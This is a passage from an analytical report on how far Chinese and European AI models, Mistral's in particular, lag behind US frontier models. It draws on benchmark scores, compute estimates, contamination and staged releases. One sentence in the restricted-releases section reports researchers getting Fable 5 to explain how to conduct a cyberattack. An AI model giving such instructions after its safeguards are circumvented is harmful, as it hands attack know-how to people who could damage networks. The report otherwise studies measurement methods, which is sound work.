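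The article also cites Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 as a gap in "intelligence", although the estimate is about cybersecurity. The article says the gap has probably grown since Fable 5.2 came out. It has grown in points, but that doesn't imply that it has grown in months.

The lag, counted from Fable 5.1, will reach nine months at the beginning of June 2027 if no better Chinese model appears by then. Before Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, China's lag on the ECI had also briefly passed nine months. If a new best Chinese model were nine months behind at release, that would be stronger evidence that the gap had widened, because no such model has been more than eight months behind at release since the summer of 2024.

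## European developers

No research group seems to publish a regular estimate of Europe's lag in months, as Epoch AI does for China. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* charts the company's Progress Index by country but examines only the United States and China in detail. Any estimate of Europe's lag therefore has to come from the scores of individual models, which means only Mistral's unless Google DeepMind counts as European.

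### Mistral's record

Epoch AI's September 2026 table includes scores for five releases of Mistral's leading models. Their lags at release, calculated by the same rule as China's, are below, along with an estimate for the newest model, Large 4.

| Mistral model | Release | ECI score | First American model at its level | Behind the US | First Chinese model at its level | Behind China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
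| Large | February 26, 2024 | 121.0 | GPT-4 | 349 days | DeepSeek-V2 | 71 days ahead |
| Large 2 | July 24, 2024 | 127.5 | GPT-4 Turbo (April version) | 106 days | Qwen2.5-72B | 57 days ahead |
| Large 2 (November version) | November 18, 2024 | 128.8 | GPT-4o | 189 days | Qwen2.5-72B | 60 days |
| Medium 3 | May 7, 2025 | 135.3 | o1-preview | 237 days | DeepSeek-R1 | 107 days |
| Medium 3.5 | April 28, 2026 | 142.5 | o1 | 497 days | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 277 days |
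| Large 4 (preview) | October 6, 2026 | about 156 | GPT-5.3 Codex | about 8 months | Kimi K3 | about 3 months |

The first lag is long mainly because GPT-4 had taken the American record from 110 points to 126 in a single step.

From July 2024 to April 2026, Mistral's lag behind the United States rose with every release, from three and a half months to 16. The first figure is very uncertain, because Large 2's 90 percent interval of 122.6 to 129.2 points allows for any lag between 34 and 498 days. The later part of the rise is much more certain. Medium 3 is 237 days behind at every point in its interval, because the best American score went from below that interval to above it on the day o1-preview and o1-mini were released. Medium 3.5 would be 377 days behind even if its true score were at the top of its interval, so the lag grew by at least four and a half months between the two releases.

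Mistral also fell in the rankings. Mistral Large ranked third among the 43 models that Epoch AI tracked when it was released, and Medium 3 ranked 25th among 115, according to Epoch AI's *Mistral Large* and *Mistral Medium 3*.

Mistral released its flagship Large 3 in December 2025, but the September table has no score for it. Xataka's *Mistral da su mayor salto hasta ahora* reports that Large 3 scored 9 points on version 4.3.2 of Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, compared with 38 for Large 4. Artificial Analysis' *Análise de inteligência, desempenho e preço do Mistral Large 3* rates Large 3 below average even among open-weight, non-reasoning models of similar size, so it is unlikely to have brought Europe much closer to the frontier.

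### How far behind is Large 4?

Large 4 came out too late for the September table, but its ECI score can be estimated from its score on the Artificial Analysis index. The preview scored 38 on that index, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*. The August version of DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 36 on the index and 155.2 on the ECI, and Kimi K3 scored 44 and 157.3. Linear interpolation between these two models gives Large 4 an ECI score of about 155.7. The estimate is rough because the 90 percent intervals for the other two models' ECI scores are about 4 and 5 points wide.

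The first American model at that level was GPT-5.3 Codex, released on February 5, 2026, 243 days before the Large 4 preview. The lag would be 215 days if the estimate is one or two points too low, and 299 days if it is one or two points too high, because GPT-5.2 Pro would then have matched Large 4 in December 2025. Large 4 was therefore probably seven to ten months behind the United States.

Large 4 cut Europe's lag by more than half. On the day before its launch, Europe's best model was still Medium 3.5, and the lag had grown to 657 days, or almost 22 months. Mistral gained about 13 points in a little over five months, a gain that had taken the American frontier more than 13 months.

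The gap looks wider when measured in points. In early October, Large 4 was 20 points behind Claude Opus 5.5, the leader on Artificial Analysis' index. By late November, the finished version had 26 points, according to Artificial Analysis' *Mistral*, and was 39 behind Claude Fable 5.2. Some of this increase comes from the new tests in version 5.0 of the index. The Large 4 preview, which Artificial Analysis scored on both the old and new versions of the index, dropped from 38 points to 25, a bigger loss than Kimi K3.1 Pro's or Claude Fable 5.1's.

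### When China overtook Mistral

Chinese developers passed Mistral twice in 2024. DeepSeek-V2 went ahead in May, Mistral retook the lead with Large 2 in July, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B passed Mistral again on September 19. No Mistral model has been ahead of China's best since.

Each of these leads was under 4 points, less than the uncertainty in the scores, so the exact order in 2024 is unclear. By January 2025, DeepSeek was clearly ahead of Mistral. DeepSeek-R1 scored 11 points more than Mistral's best model, and their intervals don't overlap.

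Like the lag behind the United States, the lag behind China then grew and later shrank. It reached nine months with Medium 3.5 and fell to about three with Large 4. When Large 4 was launched, at least five Chinese open-weight models still scored higher on Artificial Analysis' index, including one from the phone maker Xiaomi, previously a minor competitor in AI.

### Is Google DeepMind European?

Artificial Analysis calls Large 4 the most intelligent model from outside the United States and China. This is true only if Google DeepMind counts as American, because its Gemini 4 Argon scored higher, with 53 points on the same version of the index.

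DeepMind started in London in 2010 and still has its headquarters there. Google bought it in 2014 and merged it in 2023 with Google Brain, a research group based in California. Epoch AI lists DeepMind's models under both the United States and the United Kingdom.

Europe's lag depends heavily on whether Google DeepMind counts as European. The table shows the lag on the days Mistral released its models, first for Mistral alone and then for the better of Mistral's best model and Google DeepMind's. The last column excludes Google DeepMind from the American companies.

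| Date | Mistral alone | With Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| February 26, 2024 | 349 days | 349 days |
| July 24, 2024 | 106 days | 106 days |
| November 18, 2024 | 189 days | 67 days |
| May 7, 2025 | 237 days | 21 days |
| April 28, 2026 | 497 days | 138 days |

On the first two dates, Mistral's new model scored higher than any Gemini model in Epoch AI's table, though by only 0.3 points in July 2024. Google DeepMind then overtook Mistral and widened its lead. Its Gemini 2.5 Pro held the world record for 16 days from March 31, 2025, and its Gemini 3 Pro held it for 23 days from November 18, 2025. Epoch AI's finding that every record-setting model since 2023 was American therefore depends on counting Google DeepMind as American.

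China's lag behind the United States hardly changes without Gemini 3 Pro on the American side. GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6 would each have been 23 days closer at release, and the other Chinese records would have the same lags.

For most purposes, ownership is a better guide to a developer's nationality than location. Google decides what Google DeepMind builds and who may use it, and supplies the chips and data centres. A European government worried about losing access to American AI would not be much reassured that the company is based in London. But Google DeepMind does show that a shortage of skilled researchers can't be the whole reason Europe is behind. Since the United Kingdom has left the European Union, the EU's record consists of Mistral's models whether developers are classified by ownership or by location.

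### Computing power and money

The simplest explanation for Mistral's lag is a shortage of chips and money. Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips in its own European data centres. The training took two months, according to Qubit's *Megérkezett a Le Chonk, vagyis a Dagi, az EU legjobb AI-modellje* (2026). Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, said that Chinese rivals use two to three times as much computing power, and that scarcity had forced his team to innovate.

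These figures allow a rough estimate of the total computation. Each chip can do about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision. If the chips ran at a third of that speed for two months, the total is

3,800 × 2.5 × 10^15 × 1/3 × 5.3 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 1.7 × 10^25 operations

Mistral's largest model in late 2026 probably took about as much computation to train as GPT-4, which was released in 2023. Epoch AI estimates 2.1 × 10^25 operations for GPT-4 and, more speculatively, 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5 and 5 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok 4, both from 2025. The estimate for Mistral's model could double if the company used 8-bit arithmetic, which is faster.

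Money limits how quickly Mistral can change this. Tech.eu's *Mistral unveils le Chonk, says "significantly outperforms" any open-weight models* (2026) reports that the company raised about $3.4 billion in September 2026 at a valuation of about $24 billion. Mistral plans to have 1 gigawatt of computing capacity by 2030, according to IO+'s *Mistral Large 4* (2026). That is more than a hundred times the roughly 8 megawatts drawn by the 3,800 Grace Blackwell chips used for Large 4, at about 2 kilowatts per chip, including its share of cooling and networking.

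Large 4 itself supports this explanation. It is Mistral's biggest model, and it brought the company much closer to the frontier.

But a lack of computing power can't fully explain how Mistral fell behind China. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with only 4 × 10^24 operations, about a quarter of the estimate for Large 4. Medium 3.5 came out 15 months after R1 and scored only 3 points higher. Chinese companies got better results from fairly modest training runs, and they published the models and many of the methods.

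Besides training runs, developers need chips for experiments, generating training data and serving customers. A company with few chips can try fewer ideas before it commits to a big run, and an estimate for the final run doesn't include that disadvantage.

### Efficiency and specialised models

The other explanation is that Mistral wasn't trying to build the most capable model. Its customers are mainly businesses and governments, and many of them want a cheap model they can run on their own computers. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may get low ECI scores despite being very good in their field.

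Mistral's Medium 3 is the best example. At its launch, Willison (2025) noted in *Medium is the new large* that it cost $0.40 per million input tokens and $2 per million output tokens, compared with $3 and $15 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and that customers could run it on as few as four chips. Mistral said its benchmark scores were similar to Claude's, but it scored 6 points lower than Claude on the ECI. Its ECI score was level with that of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, which cost about the same and had come out just 23 days earlier.

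Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had reached the same score in February 2025 and was even cheaper, so Mistral was about three months behind in capability at a given price. That gap is much shorter than the eight months between the first American model at Medium 3's level and Medium 3 itself, so comparing flagships understates how well Mistral was doing in 2025.

Efficiency is a weaker explanation for Medium 3.5's low score. Two weeks before that model's release, Alibaba published Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, a small model with 35 billion parameters that uses only 3 billion of them at a time. It scored 145.0 on the ECI, against 142.5 for Medium 3.5. The intervals overlap, but if Medium 3.5 scored low only because it is efficient, a model as efficient as Qwen should have scored much lower than it did.

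Large 4 also costs more to use than some models that score higher. At list price, the preview cost $1.13 per task on Artificial Analysis' index. Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash, which has about a third as many parameters, scored 4 points more and cost $0.25. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 8 points more than Large 4 and cost $0.13. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna matched Large 4's score at about a tenth of its price per token, according to figures in Journal du Net's *Code, finance, français, cybersécurité... On a testé Mistral Large 4*.

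The case for specialisation is stronger. Journal du Net's comparison includes these results for the preview:

| Test | Large 4 | GPT-6 Astra | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index, version 4.3.2 | 38 | 53 | 45 | 44 |
| Legal work (Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark) | 16% | 5% | 8% | 13% |
| Financial analysis (Finance Agent v2) | 55% | 54% | 56% | 53% |
| Programming (DeepSWE v1.1) | 62% | 74% | 69% | 69% |
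| Command-line work (Terminal-Bench 4.0) | 23% | 60% | 39% | 17% |

Mistral's Large 4 outperformed the American flagship on legal tasks, though all four models failed most of them. In finance the four were practically tied. Someone choosing a model for a law firm could reasonably conclude that Mistral had no lag.

Mistral's best-known result, in cybersecurity, is weaker evidence of skill. Large 4 scored 82 percent on a test of reproducing and then patching real flaws, the highest of any model, while GPT-6 Astra scored zero because it refused to do the tasks. Astra was well ahead on the other two tests in Artificial Analysis' Cyber Index, with 63 percent to Large 4's 51 and 37 percent to 16, even though it declined some tasks. Mistral says a model that will do these tasks is more useful to people who defend networks. That may be right, but whether a model refuses is a matter of company policy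 and has little to do with how far behind Mistral is.

Mistral trained Large 4 for three more weeks before releasing the weights at the end of October, and the model's Terminal-Bench score rose to 41 percent, just above GLM-5.3's 40. On Artificial Analysis' index for coding agents, the two models were effectively tied, and Large 4 used 47 percent fewer tokens per task. GLM-5.3 had come out in August, so Mistral was two to three months behind China in coding, about the same as in general capability.

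Some customers may care more about control than about the lag. *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the company pitches Large 4 to businesses that fear losing access to closed AI. But Mistral's customers evidently wanted more capable models than it could build. In August 2026, it began offering them other companies' models, starting with GLM-5.3, according to CNA's *France's Mistral launches AI model it says outperforms some Chinese rivals*.

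Specialisation and price explain a good part of the lag in 2025, but very little of the 16-month lag in April 2026. The shortage of chips and Chinese companies' more effective use of their own chips are more convincing explanations for the later lag.

### Other European developers

No other European company has come close to the frontier since Mistral released its first models. Artificial Analysis ranks Mistral's Large 4 first among models from outside the United States and China, so any other European model on its index must score lower. A talk about the index, summarised in Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, listed France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates as the notable contributors beyond those two countries.

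Europe was already short of developers in 2024. It produced three notable AI models that year, compared with 40 from the United States and 15 from China, according to Stanford AI Index figures reported by Scientific American.

Before Mistral, the leading European developer was Stability AI, a London company better known for its image generator. Its Stable Beluga 2, from July 2023, scores 116.8 on the ECI, higher than any Chinese model until Yi-34B that November. But Stability AI made it by further training Llama 2, an American model from Meta, so its score is weak evidence of what European developers could build from scratch.

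The Swiss AI Initiative has a different aim for its Apertus models, and publishes their training data as well as their weights. The European Open Source AI Index, which rates models for openness, argues that Europe needs open training data more than it needs further open-weight models, and that the attention paid to Mistral crowds out smaller projects like Apertus. Apertus has no score in Epoch AI's September table, so its lag can't be calculated in the same way.

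## Whether public tests flatter the followers

The measured lag of any follower, Chinese or European, depends on which tests are used. Anyone can download the questions in a public benchmark, but the makers of held-out benchmarks keep theirs secret, so developers can't train on them. In May 2026, open-weight models were four to six months behind the best closed models on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on held-out ones. If that difference is due only to the secrecy of the questions, lags calculated mainly from public tests are much too short.

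### Ihle's comparison

The figures come from Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, who also runs WeirdML, a held-out test of unusual machine-learning tasks. Ihle (2026) announced them on May 28, and *How far behind are open models?* explains the method, which uses about 110 measurements from 17 benchmarks. The results are basically the same back to July 2024 if only Chinese open models are included.

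Ihle sets thresholds on each benchmark, usually every five percentage points, and measures how long after the first closed model passes each threshold the first open model does. On the ECI, which mixes public and held-out tests, Chinese developers took just under seven months on average to match the American records of 2025, which is between Ihle's two ranges.

The two sets of benchmarks differ in more than secrecy, as a grouping by subject makes clear:

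| Subject | Public | Held out |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | GSM8K, MATH Level 5, OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath, FrontierMath Tier 4 |
| Knowledge and science | MMLU, MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam | – |
| Programming and long tasks | Aider Polyglot, Terminal-Bench | WeirdML, METR's time horizons |
| Puzzles and trick questions | – | SimpleBench, ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 |
| Long texts | – | FictionLiveBench |

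Only mathematics and programming have both public and held-out tests, and even there the held-out ones are mostly harder. Ihle found the largest lag in reasoning, but all three reasoning benchmarks are held out, so we can't tell from the data whether the subject or the secrecy explains the larger lag.

Several faults in the data also widen the gap between the two figures. Humanity's Last Exam had almost no results for Chinese open models, so Ihle added five from public or self-reported sources, and these supply every open-model crossing on that test. Developers' own scores tend to be too high, which would make the public lag too short. On ARC-AGI, which is held out, American companies receive the questions through their own services whenever someone tests their models. Testers usually run open models through outside hosting companies to protect the questions, and these hosts sometimes run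 a model slightly worse than its developer would. Both problems make the held-out lag too long. The real difference is therefore probably smaller than the four months between the midpoints of the two ranges.

### Two coding tests

CAISI's results for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 include an example. In SWE-Bench Verified, a public test, a model has to fix 489 real problems from 12 open-source projects. In PortBench, CAISI's own unpublished test, a model rewrites a command-line program in another programming language, and hidden checks measure how much of it works. The scores below come from CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 and its earlier assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

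| Model | SWE-Bench Verified (public) | PortBench (held out) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 90% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87% | 61% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79% | 60% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73% | 41% |

GLM-5.2 is 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public test and 36 behind on the unpublished one. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found that it performed significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

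GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, and DeepSeek V4 Pro have almost the same pair of scores as Z.ai's model, so the scores don't prove that Z.ai trained its model for the public test, SWE-Bench Verified. The most likely reason all three models show this pattern is that PortBench separates strong models from weaker ones much more sharply than SWE-Bench Verified does. OpenAI may also have trained its small model with public tests in mind, but in that case the practice isn't limited to China. The leading American models also rank differently on the two tests. Opus 4.8 beats GPT-5.5 by 6 points on SWE-Bench Verified but trails it by 17 on PortBench.

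The 36 points also don't mean a longer lag in months. GPT-5.5 came out less than three months after Opus 4.6 and scored 2 points higher on SWE-Bench Verified but 18 points higher on PortBench, so a month of progress at the frontier evidently adds far more points on PortBench than on SWE-Bench Verified. GLM-5.2 came out four months after Opus 4.6 and still trails it on both tests, so its lag is more than four months on each. The published scores don't go back far enough to show how much more.

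### Puzzles and research mathematics

The lag is easier to date on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few colored grids and applies it to a new one. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on the test, states that each task was solved by at least two untrained members of the public. The foundation behind the test reports top scores only on tasks it hasn't published.

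DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 46 percent on the semi-private tasks, which the ARC Prize foundation shows only to a few outside parties. Opus 4.6 scored 63 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 79. In December 2025, the best commercial model the foundation had verified was Claude Opus 4.5, with 37.6 percent. DeepSeek scored clearly higher in April 2026, so on this test it was at most about five months behind. That is well below CAISI's overall estimate of eight months, even though the gap in points on this test is among the widest in CAISI's report. CAISI calculates the score differently from the foundation and gave Opus 4.6 about 6 points less, so DeepSeek's official score might have been somewhat higher, which would not make its lag any longer.

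A reader of *How far behind are open models?* asked how Ihle's method would count the same DeepSeek result. The reader suggested a lag of about five months for the highest thresholds, which American models had passed in November 2025, and eight or nine months for lower ones that Grok 4 or GPT-5 Pro had passed earlier. Ihle agreed. Because the method includes both figures, it gives a longer lag than one that uses only the model's final score.

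The followers do worse on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, nearly all unpublished. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reported in July 2026 that Kimi K3 had solved about 39 percent of Tier 4, the hardest part. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* notes that Kimi K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro on FrontierMath, which was then a seven-month-old model. On the ECI, Kimi K3's lag at release was less than four and a half months.

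But GPT-5.2 Pro comes from OpenAI, which funded FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* discloses that OpenAI has access to 28 of the 48 unpublished Tier 4 problems and their solutions. This doesn't prove that OpenAI trained on them, but the seven-month figure compares Moonshot with the only developer with access to most of the test. Scores on the other 20 problems would be fairer, but with so few problems a score of 40 percent has a standard error of 11 points. Comparisons over time also need care. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that Epoch found issues with two of the problems in January 2026, and its title indicates that the original version is no longer current.

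### Why followers may do worse on held-out tests

Contamination means that test questions or their answers ended up in a model's training data. SWE-Bench Verified is an obvious candidate, since its problems come from public code whose later versions contain the fixes. The memorized code that Irregular found in GLM-5.3's successful runs is direct evidence of contamination, but Irregular had found it in closed models too. Contamination makes China's lag look shorter only if Chinese models have more of it.

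New questions of a familiar kind are the best check, because a model that relied on memorized answers would do much worse on them. On June 19, 2026, days after GLM-5.2 came out, Artificial Analysis released a new test of office work, such as sorting messy files. GLM-5.2 could not have trained on this test, yet it scored higher than the two-month-old GPT-5.5, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. Memorized answers therefore can't be the main reason Chinese models do well.

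A developer can also train a model for the type of task in a well-known test without using the test's questions. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* describes this as standard across much of the industry and says many companies buy training data for benchmarks on which they are behind. Z.ai probably cares slightly more about public rankings than OpenAI or Anthropic does, because the rankings directly affect its share price. It built GLM-5.3 from the same base model as GLM-5.2 and only extended the later stage of training, in which a model practises particular kinds of task. Interconnects considers the resulting scores genuine but thinks GLM-5.3 is probably good at fewer things than its American rivals.

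Training of this sort should help much more on new questions of a familiar type than on unfamiliar ones, and GLM-5.2's results roughly match that. It did well on the new office exam, but Hindustan Times puts it about seven months behind on WeirdML and a year behind on SimpleBench, which uses trick questions to test common sense. Ihle's explanation there is that Chinese developers appear, possibly unwittingly, to "teach to the test". GLM-5.2's result on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a public test of command-line work, fits this pattern too. Digital Applied (2026) lists it at 81.0, up from 63.5 for GLM-5.1 ten weeks earlier and only 4 points behind Opus 4.8, but GLM-5.2 didn't set a Chinese record on the ECI.

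Ihle suspects that the lag in real work is even longer, because even held-out tests favor tasks with answers that a computer can check, and every developer trains on such tasks. Ihle calls this speculation, and the office exam is evidence against it.

Developers also choose which results to publish. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* sorted the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot reported for Kimi K3 and found that 24 tested vision or agentic work. None tested cybersecurity or very long texts, and none was a serious test of mathematics. Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35. Such selection makes a model look better even if its developer never trained for the tests. Independent testers can avoid this by choosing their benchmarks beforehand, as CAISI did.

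Another possibility is that Chinese models are weaker at long tasks and that held-out tests contain more long tasks. If so, the gap should also be wide on long public tests, and it is in CAISI's results. GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by 31 points on CTF-Archive-Diamond and 19 on ExploitBench, CAISI's two cybersecurity tests, both of which are public. The gap was 4 or 5 points on the two public science tests, where the model only answers questions.

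AISI's cybersecurity study is better evidence, because AISI used its own tests throughout and they differed mainly in length. GLM-5.2's lag was almost three months longer on the simulated network than on the narrow tasks, equal to most of the difference Ihle found between public and held-out tests. A cleaner experiment would use one unpublished test with short and long versions of the same tasks.

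How a tester runs an open model can also affect its score, but given CAISI's precautions, faulty hosting is unlikely to explain much of a 36-point gap on PortBench.

Limits on output are harder to rule out. CAISI allowed each model up to a million tokens per PortBench task, with different kinds of token weighted differently. Chinese models often need more text to reach the same answer. In one study that Hindustan Times cites, a DeepSeek model used 23 times as many tokens as its OpenAI rival for much the same result. A model that uses more tokens reaches the limit sooner. If CAISI raised the limit and the Chinese scores rose much more than the American ones, the limit would explain part of the gap.

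Two explanations, training aimed at familiar tasks and weakness on long ones, fit the results better than contamination or poor set-ups do. They also matter more to users. A company that wants help with ordinary programming may never notice the longer lag, but one that needs a model to work alone for days probably will.

### Tests belong to their time

Public tests also become less useful as models improve. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, that every benchmark is the product of an era. Its makers design it to distinguish between the models of its time, developers improve their models until nearly all new ones score close to the maximum, and then everyone loses interest in it. The analysis divides the history of language models into eras of early scaling, reasoning and agentic work, and uses different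 tests for each. For the early era, from 2022 to 2024, it uses GSM8K, HumanEval, TriviaQA and MMLU-Pro, which consist mostly of simple questions, word problems and short programming tasks.

A fixed set of tests is therefore a poor measure of models from other periods. On GSM8K, the best American and Chinese models of 2026 would seem to have no lag between them, and on AISI's simulated network every model from 2023 would fail near the start. Item response theory solves only part of this problem, because it assumes that old and new tests measure the same underlying ability. Cloutier and colleagues think instead that each era brought a new kind of usefulness.

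In each era, the gap widens when a leading company makes an advance, then narrows as the others work out how it did so and catch up. Cloutier and colleagues find that the time open models take to match an era's first closed model has halved with each era.

That would be an impressive acceleration, but three eras provide only two comparisons. The tests were also chosen by personal judgment and popularity, and followers have the most reason to train for popular tests.

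The first model of an era can also be easy to match. On the ECI, DeepSeek-R1 surpassed o1-preview after 130 days, but o3, from the same era, went unmatched for 286 days. Measuring only the time taken to match the first model leaves out this longer wait, so the average lag may not be shrinking even if catch-up times for first models are halving.

### The effect on the trend

A difference between public and held-out tests can be large without affecting whether the lag is growing. If b is the number of months by which the lag on held-out tests exceeds the lag on public ones, then

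held-out lag = public lag + b

As long as b stays the same, the public and held-out lags rise and fall together. They also move in the same direction if the held-out lag is always 1.8 times the public one, the ratio between the midpoints of Ihle's two ranges, but then when the public lag grows by one month a year, the held-out lag grows by almost two.

Only a change in b can create or hide a trend. Suppose the held-out lag grows from seven months to nine, while b grows from two months to four because Chinese developers get better at training for public tests. The public lag would stay at five months, and anyone relying on public tests would conclude that the gap had not changed.

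Ihle's results are the best evidence on whether this has happened. On both sets of benchmarks, the lag was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and had grown by May 2026. The sets have no tests in common, so a change in b alone would have moved only one curve. The growth was therefore probably real, and it agrees with the ECI, on which China's lag at release rose until March 2026. But Ihle's data end before GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so they can't show whether the narrowing since then also appears on held-out tests.

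Two held-out tests have results from different dates, and neither suggests that the lag has grown since 2025. On WeirdML, *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that no open model had matched o1-preview's advance after 11 months, while GLM-5.2 was about seven months behind in June 2026. On ARC-AGI-2, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored below Grok 4, which was more than six months older, and three months later DeepSeek V4 Pro was about five months behind. These comparisons are rough because the first WeirdML figure measures a wait that hadn't ended and the second a completed one, and because the ARC-AGI-2 scores come from different testers. But Ihle told Hindustan Times in June that the American lead looked steady and wasn't widening as some had expected.

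A change in the mix of tests can produce a false trend even if b stays constant. CAISI's eight benchmarks for Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 included neither of the held-out tests, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, ARC-AGI-2 was the whole of one domain and PortBench was half of another, so together they had 30 percent of the weight. If b is four months, as Ihle's figures imply, moving that much weight from public to held-out tests lengthens the measured lag by a little over a month. CAISI dropped ARC-AGI-2 for GLM-5.2. With equal weights for the remaining four domains, the held-out share fell to about 13 percent, which would account for roughly three weeks of the apparent fall in the lag from eight months to six.

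Artificial Analysis has moved much further towards secret tests, raising their share of its Intelligence Index from 20 to 45 percent in September 2026. By the same rough calculation, that alone would lengthen the followers' lag on the index by about a month. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3* gives the Chinese model 32 points on version 5.0 of the index, compared with 45 on version 4.3.2. Mistral's Large 4 preview lost just as many points and Claude Fable 5.1 far fewer, so the new tests were harder for both the Chinese and the European follower.

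## Unreleased models and the choice of dates

Outside testers can only run the models they have access to, whether their questions are public or secret. Nearly every estimate of the lag therefore compares released models, and companies often have better ones internally. Epoch AI gives this as one reason its four-month estimate for open-weight models may be too short. The leading closed developers sometimes withhold their best models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, and a model with few public results gets no ECI score.

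Delaney and Acharya (2025) write in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that American developers use each major model internally for months before releasing it. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it already had another model that could perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad and that it planned to hold back for months. In July 2025, an American government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models.

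### One model, two dates

OpenAI announced o3 on December 20, 2024, and released it 117 days later, on April 16, 2025. Epoch AI's comparison of the United States and China uses the release date, though the table behind it lists both. Counting from the release, China took 286 days to match o3, with Kimi K2.5. Counting from the announcement, it took 403 days, almost as long as it took to match GPT-4.

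The choice of dates also affects the trend. For the 14 Chinese records since September 2024, the average lag rose from 123 days for the first seven to 175 for the last seven. But three of the first seven lags and one of the last seven are measured from o3. Using o3's announcement date raises the two averages to 173 and 191 days, which removes about two-thirds of the increase.

There are good reasons to prefer the April date. Only OpenAI and a few testers could use o3 before then, and the released version differed from the one OpenAI had shown in December. Using the December date fairly would also require announcement dates for every other model. Epoch AI's table lists 51 days between the launch of xAI's Grok 3 and its availability to developers, and 19 days between the same two dates for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, though neither model set a national record. However, an American company first had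 the ability even earlier than December.

### Restricted and withdrawn models in 2026

In 2026, several American models reached the public in stages or not at all. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that staff first got an early version on February 24, after a 24-hour review of whether it might damage the company's own systems. Anthropic announced the model on April 7 but decided against a general release, because it could independently find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. The company gave access only to selected partners that maintain important software. The group later grew to several hundred organisations, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5*.

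Anthropic released its next model on June 9 in two versions with different safeguards, Mythos 5 for approved users and Fable 5 for everyone, after using it extensively in-house. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, researchers at Amazon then got Fable 5 to explain how to conduct a cyberattack, and on June 12 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. Selected organisations could use Mythos 5 again from June 26, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first, according to the German broadcaster DW.

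| Model | First internal use | Announcement | Restricted access | General release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | – | December 20, 2024 | – | April 16, 2025 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | February 24, 2026 | April 7, 2026 | From April 7, 2026 | None |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Before June 9, 2026 | June 9, 2026 | June 9–12, 2026, and from June 26 | None |
| Claude Fable 5 | Before June 9, 2026 | June 9, 2026 | – | June 9–12, 2026, and from July 1 |
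| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | Before July 9, 2026 | July 9, 2026 |

The same Chinese success can look fast or slow depending on the date chosen for the American milestone. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had outscored Fable 5 on Artificial Analysis' Progress Index by November 4. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* estimates that Mythos Preview and Fable 5 were about equally capable, at 161 and 160 points on the ECI, so either can serve as the American milestone.

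| Starting date in 2026 | Days until November 4 |
|---|---|
| February 24, first internal use of Mythos Preview | 253 |
| April 7, restricted release of Mythos Preview | 211 |
| June 9, general release of Fable 5 | 148 |
| July 1, return of Fable 5 | 126 |

The longest figure is twice the shortest. It is also the least certain, because the version Anthropic's staff used in February may have been weaker than the one the company announced in April.

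The April date is the best one for judging how long American defenders could use Mythos Preview to find and repair flaws before anyone else had a model like it. Delaney and Acharya call such a period an "adaptation buffer". If Z.ai's GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview in cybersecurity in August, which testers dispute, the buffer lasted about four months.

The American frontier can only rise, so Fable 5's withdrawal didn't lower it. But customers in late June could no longer choose Fable 5. GLM-5.2, released that month, was 9 points behind Fable 5 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index but only 4 behind GPT-5.5, which was still on sale.

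Fable 5 also filters certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and building advanced AI. Its apps pass these requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8, and its service for developers blocks them by default. After July 1, some routine coding requests went to Opus 4.8 as well. Tests of the public model on these subjects can therefore produce lower scores than approved users would get from Mythos 5, which makes a Chinese model without such filters look closer to the frontier than it is.

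### Looking back and looking forward

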